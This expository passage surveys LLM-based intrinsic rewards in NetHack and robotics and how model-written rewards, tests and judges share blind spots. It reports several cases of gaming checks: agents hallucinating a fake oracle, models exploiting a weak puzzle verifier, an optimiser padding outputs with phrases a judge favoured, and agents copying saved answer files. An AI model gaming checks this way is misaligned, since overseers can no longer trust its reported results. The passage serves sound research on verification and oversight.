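Older methods reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best known is Random Network Distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The reward is the prediction error, which is high in situations the agent has rarely seen.

Novelty alone is a poor guide in a large world because some things, such as television static and the moving leaves of a tree, are always new. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) gives the example of a game about crossing a frozen lake, where an agent that seeks novelty might discover new ways to fall into holes. A language model is trained on text that describes keys opening doors, so it can favour picking up a key before the agent has ever opened anything.

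*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, which uses a language model to suggest goals. At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words, and the language model lists things to do, such as chopping down a tree. After the agent acts, another program describes the result. ELLM computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of this description and of each goal. The highest similarity becomes the reward if it is above a threshold. The agent can be rewarded for each goal only once per attempt.

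In Crafter, ELLM's agents unlocked about six achievements per attempt, while agents trained on novelty unlocked fewer than three. Two hand-coded rewards show how much common sense helped. Agents rewarded for every new combination of action and object, including nonsense such as drinking a tree, also unlocked fewer than three achievements, while agents rewarded only for sensible combinations unlocked nine. Filtering out nonsense therefore added about six achievements, and ELLM captured roughly half of that gain. About a third of the goals it rewarded still went against common sense. But Du and colleagues had added actions such as "eat zombie" to the game, which made common sense more valuable than in the original.

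### Motif step by step

ELLM needs the model's suggestions at every step, which is too slow for NetHack, where training takes billions of steps. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, collect the model's judgments in advance:

1. **Collect events.** Agents trained on NetHack's score play the game, and the system saves about ten million observations with their messages. It saves no actions or rewards.
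2. **Compare pairs.** Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compares the messages in 500,000 pairs of observations. It summarises what it knows about NetHack, analyses both messages, and then chooses one or neither.
3. **Fit a reward model.** A small network learns to give each message a score, using the Bradley–Terry model. A choice of "neither" counts as half a vote for each message.
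4. **Adjust for repetition.** The system rescales the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, removes low scores and reduces the reward for repeated messages.
5. **Train the agent.** The agent learns from the adjusted score, either alone or added to the game's reward.

If s is a message's rescaled score and N is the number of times it has appeared in the current attempt, the intrinsic reward is

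r_int = s / N³ if s is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise.

The total reward is

r = α₁ × r_int + α₂ × (the game's reward),

where α₁ and α₂ are weights.

The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Even if the message repeats forever, the total is only about 1.2 times the first reward, since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … ≈ 1.2. This removes most of the incentive to keep collecting the same small reward, as the agent in DoorKey did by walking in circles. Without the division by N³, the agent got stuck in loops, seeking weapons and armour that its action set didn't allow it to use.

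The messages with the highest scores include "The door opens.", "You descend the stairs." and "You kill the newt!" Opening a door achieves nothing by itself but often leads to later gains, so Motif rewards the agent for this early step. This makes learning easier because the agent doesn't have to discover the connection between the two itself.

Some of the judgments rest on bad reasoning. In one example, Llama 2 preferred a message about a "staircase up" to one about solid stone on the grounds that a staircase could lead deeper into the dungeon, although this one led up. The model also tended to favour longer messages.

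### Scores in NetHack

Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, averaged over ten training runs. Agents trained on both did best, and sometimes doubled the score of the agents whose play had supplied the messages. RND and two other novelty methods brought no significant improvement over training on the score. A version that gave every message the same value was not competitive, so rewarding messages regardless of their content doesn't explain the gain.

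The agents also played differently. Those trained on the score rushed down the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while those trained on Motif's reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of attempts, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, though the latter varied widely between runs.

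The result is less surprising because Klissarov and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Motif's reward is therefore partly a shaped version of the score. The messages also came from agents at different stages of training on the score, and the comparison doesn't count the billion steps of that training. When the researchers removed the hints from the prompt, Motif still did well, but its scores were noticeably lower.

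NetHack's score is also a doubtful measure of good play, as the 2021 competition showed, so *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) mainly uses a measure based on recorded human games. But Motif's advantage doesn't depend on the score. On two tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif made significant progress, while agents trained on the task reward, with or without RND, never succeeded. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster, but RND ended with a higher success rate.

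### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest task in the study was to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. The agent got a reward of 50 for standing next to the oracle and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added, agents succeeded in about 30% of attempts.

But when the researchers looked at how the agents played, they found that they almost never left the first level. The agents had learned to:

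1. survive for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen
2. kill it and eat its corpse, which made them hallucinate
3. approach another monster without attacking it, even if it attacked them
4. stay alive until the hallucination made the monster look like the oracle.

The success check tested only which character appeared next to the agent, so it counted the disguised monster as the oracle. In the terms used for the robot hand, this is hacking of the fitness, because the success rate itself was wrong.

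Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards produce acceptable behaviour separately but misaligned behaviour together. Agents trained on the task reward alone died or wandered without ever seeing an oracle, real or imagined, so the task just seemed too hard. Motif's reward alone encouraged fighting, exploring and staying alive, but did not reward standing next to an oracle.

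Both rewards contributed to this behaviour. Motif's reward taught the agents to survive and to kill monsters. It may also have taught them to eat corpses, since the game's offers to eat a corpse are among the highest-scoring messages. The task reward then made the hallucination worth repeating. With the weights in the paper, finding the oracle earns 10 × 50 = 500, while a new message one standard deviation above average earns 0.1. Hallucinating the oracle once therefore earned as much as 5,000 such messages, which was easily enough to make the agents stop attacking monsters at the right moment, even though Motif's reward favours combat.

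Inspecting either reward separately would not have revealed the problem. There is nothing alarming in a list of the messages Motif rewards most, and an ordinary agent earned zero task reward in every attempt. Recording how deep the agents went would have exposed the problem immediately, because the real oracle is never on the first level.

However, the name "misalignment by composition" overemphasizes the combination of rewards. The success check was faulty before anyone added Motif's reward, and a different method that explored equally well might have found the same trick. Dharna and colleagues recount that earlier algorithms tested in this environment had not found it, and that Motif's developers suspected deeper exploration had exposed their agents to rarer parts of the game. On this reading, one reward had a hidden fault and the other made the agent capable enough to reach it. A clearer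 case of misalignment by composition would need two rewards without any such fault.

Two further experiments changed one part of the setup at a time:

| Setup | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Nothing useful |
| Task reward and Motif, original prompt | To hallucinate the oracle on the first level |
| Task reward and Motif, reworded prompt | To go down the dungeon and find the oracle |
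| Original prompt, success counted only when not hallucinating | To find the real oracle, but less often |

The last row shows that repairing the check worked. The third row is more worrying because the new prompt meant almost the same as the old one, except that it referred to "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. This rewording slightly changed the model's preferences, and therefore the intrinsic reward, and the agent learned a completely different strategy. The rewording did not significantly change the game score, which an agent can raise in many ways.

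### Judging events during training

Motif needs a varied collection of recorded play before training can start. Collecting it usually requires an agent that can already play a little, which is hard to get when rewards are rare. ONI, the system by Zheng and colleagues, removes this requirement by having the language model label the agent's own messages while the agent trains. The model runs on a separate machine, so the game never pauses for labeling. It labels at most about 0.04% of the observations, starting with the newest.

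The researchers tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward. The simplest stores each message with a label of helpful or unhelpful and looks up the label when the message appears again. The second trains a small classifier on these labels so that it can also judge unseen messages. The third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on the score and on two tasks that involve descending the dungeon, and did somewhat worse on the oracle task. The researchers kept the oracle task despite its known hack, so success on it is hard to interpret.

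The lookup table did almost as well, probably because the same few messages recur early in the game. Its performance collapsed when the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, while the classifier's barely changed. Comparing pairs brought no clear benefit and failed completely when the system stored each message only once, possibly because the most frequent messages, such as the blank one, then appeared in too few pairs for the reward model to learn their value.

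One of ONI's baselines has no language model, yet it came close to Motif and ONI on the standard tasks, which raises doubts about how much the language model contributes. The baseline rewards messages only for how similar their words are to the words in the goal, and it reduces the reward for repeated messages, as Motif does. Without that reduction, it never succeeded on the three tasks in that test. For the early part of NetHack, a rough filter that favours words like "kill" and "gold" may be enough, provided that the reward shrinks as messages repeat.

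The language model's advantage appeared with more complex instructions. The researchers gave ONI and the word-matching baseline two opposite goals, to collect gold without fighting and to fight without collecting gold. The baseline trained two nearly identical agents, because both goals mention gold and monsters. ONI's agents behaved differently, as instructed. However, ONI's prompt included worked examples that the researchers had relabeled for each goal, so people supplied part of the judgment.

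### One reward for each skill

A single reward for "good play" doesn't lead an agent through a long sequence of different goals. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained five separate skills in NetHack: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. A person described each skill in words, and each had its own reward derived from a language model's comparisons. The language model also wrote code that decided when each skill could start and stop, and for each new task it wrote a program that switched between the skills.

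Messages alone weren't enough to distinguish the skills, so the model also received the player's dungeon and experience levels. It judged how the game had changed over 100 steps rather than judging a single moment.

The table shows how often agents reached three places in the game. MaestroMotif did not train on these tasks, while the other agents trained on each one separately.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and game score |
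|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, where the oracle lives | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

When the same study had Llama 3.1 choose the agent's actions directly, the agent reached the Gnomish Mines in only 0.1% of attempts. In these experiments, the model was much better at judging play than at choosing actions. MaestroMotif also completed between 7% and 25% of attempts at three multi-stage tasks, on which Motif always failed.

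These gains also depend on human knowledge. The researchers chose both the skills and the test tasks, and the skills suit the tasks well. The skill for going down helps an agent reach a deep level, and the trading skill helps with a test of trading. The agents also had to learn the skills together, because most skills failed to improve when trained separately. An agent that can't explore, for example, rarely meets a shopkeeper to trade with.

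### Interesting images

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) extended Motif to environments without captions. GPT-4 chooses the more interesting of two images, and a network learns a reward from these choices. The tests used MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on NetHack, and a simulated robot arm at a desk.

Motif's adjustment for repetition needs messages that can be counted. SENSEI instead adds a reward for uncertainty. Eight networks predict what will happen next, and the more their predictions differ, the less familiar the situation is. The total is

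reward = interest + β × disagreement,

with a larger β once the interest is above a threshold. The agent therefore looks for an interesting situation first and then tries new actions there.

In a task where the agent has to find a key and open a chest, it opened the chest much more often with the uncertainty reward than without it. An agent rewarded only for interest picked up the key, went to the chest and hovered next to it, because standing there with the key earned a high reward at every step, while opening the chest ended the attempt. The same fault appears when a designer rewards a robot hand for keeping a cube close to its target.

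In the desk environment, SENSEI's agent interacted more with most objects than agents trained on uncertainty alone or on RND, although this comparison used only three training runs. The original prompt listed what counts as interesting, such as holding an object or opening the drawer. A version that had GPT-4 write its own description of the scene did about as well.

GPT-4's labels were noisy. On the robot task, the researchers had it judge each pair from two camera angles and kept only the pairs with matching answers, about 70% of them. In MiniHack, GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer, possibly because the default character's horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

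### Steering and knowledge of the game

Changing one sentence in Motif's prompt can redirect the agent. Compared with a prompt that contained no hints, asking for gold led to 106% more gold, asking for combat led to 150% more kills, and asking for descent led the agent only 17% deeper. As a side effect, the combat reward also favoured the game's question about whether to attack the player's own dog, which the prompt hadn't excluded.

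All these methods depend on what the model has learned about the game from its training text. Llama 2 correctly described NetHack's goal of retrieving an amulet from the depths of the dungeon. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described the game as a first-person shooter, so its preferences would have been of little use. Larger Llama 2 models led to higher success rates. With the newer Llama 3.1, Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so a small model may now have learned enough for the early game.

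A gap in the model's knowledge can block progress permanently. In Crafter, ELLM's model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never received a reward for making one. A model can also fail when the captions don't show how well the agent is playing. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) used Motif as a baseline on its own tasks. The reward model predicted the language model's preferences correctly 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper contrasts these tasks with games in which lost health or gathered resources indicate how well an agent is playing, whatever the task. The result comes from another team's single adaptation of Motif, so a better prompt or better captions might have helped.

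None of these studies separates a language model's general common sense from its memories of a particular game. A study could test this by keeping NetHack's rules but renaming its monsters and objects, or by reversing some of their effects. Du and colleagues mention research in which people explored video games much less effectively once the objects had lost their familiar meanings. A language model would probably have the same difficulty, and if monsters and objects kept their names but had different effects, its rewards could mislead the agent.

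Another option is to train the model on the game. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLM on preferences between goals, drawn from recorded play in the Crafter-style game Craftax-Classic. Models without this training often needed carefully designed prompts and could suggest goals that didn't fit the situation. Agents guided by the tuned model collected diamonds earlier and scored higher than those trained with the other methods tested. But this approach again requires recordings of the game, which are hardest to obtain for an unfamiliar game with rare rewards.

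## When models write both the reward and the check

People wrote the NetHack success check that accepted a hallucinated oracle. In some newer systems, a language model writes both the reward and the success check. This can create a shared blind spot, where the same misunderstanding causes a fault in the reward and keeps the check from catching it. For example, two different sets of four numbers can describe the same rotation. A model that forgets this may write a faulty cube reward, and then a test that never tries the second set.

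### How much a second check adds

Suppose an author overlooks 20% of the faults in its own code, and a checker also overlooks 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults. More generally, if each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

With ρ at 0.5, the author and the checker both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of faults. The checker catches 80% of all faults but only 40% of the faults that matter, which are the ones the author missed.

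Adding more checkers also helps less than it seems. The table assumes that each checker misses 20% of faults and that some faults are harder than others for every checker to catch (a beta-binomial model).

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 3.7% |

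Nine correlated checks therefore miss about as much as two independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used the same model to predict the accuracy of juries of copies of one language model, and its predictions were within two percentage points of the real results. For juries of a Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97. With the smallest version, going from one juror to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

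### One prompt for the reward and the success test

In Eureka, the language model writes the reward, but the fitness measure comes from the people who built the benchmark. A system that invents its own tasks has no benchmark to supply that measure. *GenDexHand* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude Sonnet 4 to propose tasks for a simulated robot hand, such as putting an apple in a bowl, and to lay out the scene. The model then writes three functions in response to a single prompt: a dense reward, a test called `evaluate` that decides whether the attempt succeeded or failed, and one that gives the policy extra observations.

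Suppose that when the model writes the reward and the test for the apple task, it mistakenly treats anything within 12 centimetres of the bowl's centre as in the bowl. According to the size guide in one of the system's prompts, the bowl is about 15 centimetres across and the apple about 8, so an apple leaning against the outside of the bowl has its centre about 11.5 centimetres from the bowl's centre. The reward would increase as the apple moved closer, and the test would count an apple on the table as a success. The policy would have a high reward and a high success rate without ever lifting the apple over the rim.

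The error can also spread to later stages of a task. When the model writes functions for the next stage, it receives the previous stage's success test and an instruction to align the new thresholds with that test.

GenDexHand has outside checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from another company, looks at each scene from three camera positions and suggests corrections, such as halving the size of a microwave. It reviews only the scene, not the reward or the success test. A person can also comment on the three functions before the model rewrites them. Chen and colleagues write that generated functions work on the simplest task, opening a cabinet, as long as they are "accurate and consistent". A reward and a test with the same mistake would be consistent but not accurate, and the mistake would also raise the paper's success rates, which appear to come from the generated tests.

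### Model-written tasks and graders for language models

Developers of language models use similar arrangements to train agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Agent World Model* (2026), language models write the tasks and the simulated environments, which average about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools each. For each task, a model writes a Python function that compares the environment's database before and after the agent's work. The model then writes criteria for success and failure. Another language model uses these criteria to judge the result, and its verdict becomes the reward.

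*AutoForge* (2025) uses a model to turn software tools' documentation into a working simulation, and *ASTRA* (2026) generates Python environments with rules that check the agent's answers. Both are research systems, so they are weak evidence of how much the leading laboratories rely on model-written checks.

The researchers know that verification is a weak point. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that tasks written in a single pass often only sound difficult and are hard to verify reliably, so its design requires tasks to be solvable and verifiable. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) accepts a generated task only after "gold verification". In programming, a gold solution is a known correct answer. Running one against the tests shows that they accept at least one correct answer, but not that they reject wrong ones.

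### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
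| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because their wrong answers were counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

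Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

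where the observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. A judge's scores rose with a model's similarity to it, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for the model's accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

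In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

Better models may still miss fewer of the same faults, even if their misses are more correlated. If each model's miss rate fell from 20% to 10% while the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the rate at which both miss the same fault would fall from 12% to about 7%. A designer who assumed the misses were independent would wrongly expect 1%.

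### Tests written after the code

The closest evidence on models checking their own work comes from ordinary programming. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models solve problems from three programming benchmarks. For each problem, the researchers chose the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, excluding any that did not run or failed more than half. The models then wrote new tests, either with the faulty code in view or from the problem description alone.

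Tests written with the code in view caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference. A model that sees the code tends to write tests whose expected results match whatever the code does.

Hiding the code is therefore an easy improvement, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. Some were hard to find because the researchers had selected difficult ones. Others may come from the model misreading the problem the same way each time. Comparing these tests with tests from a different model would help separate the two explanations.

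GenDexHand prompts the model to write the reward first and the success test second, so the reward is already in the model's context when it writes the test. GenDexHand could instead request the test first, in a separate conversation that contains only the task description and the simulator's interface.

### What training does to a weak verifier

A flaw in a verifier matters more once a model trains against it because, as with selecting rewards on a fixed score, the training favours whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with logic puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model must find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east".

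The weak verifier checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east", which isn't a general rule. The stronger verifier first renames all the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties, so that a general rule still works and a list of train names doesn't.

The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored each copy with both verifiers. For the copy trained with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept rising while the stronger one's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the stronger verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per verifier on one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed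 only in the verifier.

Finished models from OpenAI also used the shortcut. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-4o solved almost none of the puzzles but used no shortcuts, so being unable to solve them doesn't explain the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, which they presume OpenAI used for the GPT-5 reasoning models but not for GPT-4o. Some shortcuts looked like general rules, including one GPT-5 answer that was phrased as a rule but listed the names of individual cars.

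### A judge that rewarded phrases

A language model can exploit a judge without any change to its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that review contracts for violations. One model rewrites the reviewer's instructions, and the system keeps the new version if the measured results don't get worse. In some tests, another model judges whether the reviewer's explanation matches a human expert's. All the models came from one family.

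The judge weighted certain standard phrases heavily. The optimising model added an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed passage full of those phrases, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The reviewer's precision in finding violations did not change. Test sets of this kind had fewer than 20 cases each, so the percentages are rough.

A judge can also notice a fault and approve of it. In Wahi's tests of code quality, one program contained passwords and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. If the model that writes a reward function has the same preference, this judge will approve the mistake.

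Over four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring rules, its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. However, a model calibrated on human scores had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 programs, so this figure partly measures agreement between models. RoboReward's test set has a similar problem, because GPT-5 mini helped make its labels.

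### Evidence that hides the fault

The model that writes a reward and the model that checks the result can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the VLM judge scored clips even though the camera angle hid the outcome of the task, and people discovered the problem only when they inspected the clips. The researchers then rendered the clips again from a better angle. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, which can mislead both models in the same way.

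Replacing the judge would not have helped here, because the camera didn't show the relevant outcome. The researchers recommend checking systematically whether a judge can observe that outcome before trusting its scores.

### Using another model family

The most obvious remedy is to have a different company's model check the work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much independence this brings. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the majority label as correct.

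The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

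Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. That disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap. A separate task, choosing the better of two answers, gave a similar result of 2.0 effective votes.

If the correlation of 0.39 also applied to reward code, two checkers that each miss 20% of faults would both miss about 10% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Using checkers from different model families removes errors specific to one developer's training, but not errors caused by an ambiguous task description, a bad camera angle or text that all the models learned from. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* likewise found that mixing families did not make errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt.

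### Execution and formal proof

Running code gives evidence that doesn't depend on what a model believes about the code. In Wahi's system, fixed rules test each proposed change, for example by checking that the instructions still produce output in the required format. The system rejects any change that fails, even if the model that reviews changes approves it. Over about 50 rounds, such rules and automatic comparisons of results blocked or reversed 13 changes. Before these safeguards were added, the optimising model once replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program then gave everything a default score of 3. These scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's own ratings had been, so the system selected the broken version.

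Running a test doesn't correct it if it checks the wrong condition. The 12-centimetre test for the apple would run without errors but return the wrong answer every time the apple leaned against the bowl. The database comparison in Agent World Model has the same limit, because a model determines which changes the function checks for.

Unlike a test, a formal proof covers every possible input. A designer could prove, for instance, that a cube reward never changes when all four numbers describing the cube's rotation reverse their signs. The proof checker would reject a faulty argument whichever model wrote it. But it doesn't check whether the proven statement expresses what the designer wants, or whether the simulator matches a real hand. If one model writes both the statement and the reward, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. A person should therefore read the statement, which may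 be much shorter than the proof.

### Hidden tests written by people

People can write tests that neither the author nor the optimising model sees. Wahi's largest test set had 100 contract cases. The system used 81 to improve the instructions and held back 19, reporting only the overall pass rate on these. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the first group and 10.5 on the second, which suggests the improvement was real. Most of the other test sets were too small for this comparison, because with only four to eight hidden cases, a single case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

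Tests aren't necessarily good because a human wrote them. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests on 29 real bugs in Python programs. Tests from a language model that could look up relevant context caught 69% of the bugs, while the existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison probably favours the model, because bugs that existing tests catch are less likely to last long enough to be included in such a collection. Still, the result suggests using both kinds of test, and choosing human authors for their independence rather than their thoroughness.

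Some errors remain even with good hidden tests. A hidden test can't catch violations of a requirement that its author never considered. People may read an ambiguous instruction the same way the model does, and they have trouble judging contact force from video.

### Searching for faults

Another option is to train or instruct a model to find cases where the reward is wrong. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) trains a model to write tests that faulty programs fail, without showing it a correct solution. Each test needs an input that triggers the fault and the correct output for that input. A shared blind spot can return when the model supplies the output. A model searching for reward errors might find the case where the apple leans against the bowl, but if it also treats 12 centimetres as close enough, it will record "success" as the correct output.

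Some tests avoid this problem because they don't require the correct output. Any valid rule should stay valid when the trains are renamed. Likewise, the reward for putting an apple in a bowl shouldn't change when the whole scene is moved 10 centimetres to the left. A model can generate thousands of such variations, but someone has to identify which changes shouldn't matter. Moving the scene wouldn't reveal the 12-centimetre mistake, because the distance between the apple and the bowl stays the same.

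Wahi also uses "canary" cases, which no honest reviewer can pass. The idea came from a contract case whose answer key mistakenly treated a full stop in an ordinary sentence as a serious violation. Agents with access to saved result files copied the answers and passed all 47 cases, including this one. Without access, the success rate was 68.1%. A canary can reveal this kind of cheating however the agent obtained the answers, but it wouldn't necessarily detect explanations that only match phrases that a judge scores highly.

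Designers can plant faults in reward code and measure how much their author model's misses overlap with their checker's. If each model misses 20 of 100 planted faults, including 12 that both miss, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The true overlap may be higher, because planted faults include only mistakes that a person or model could think of.
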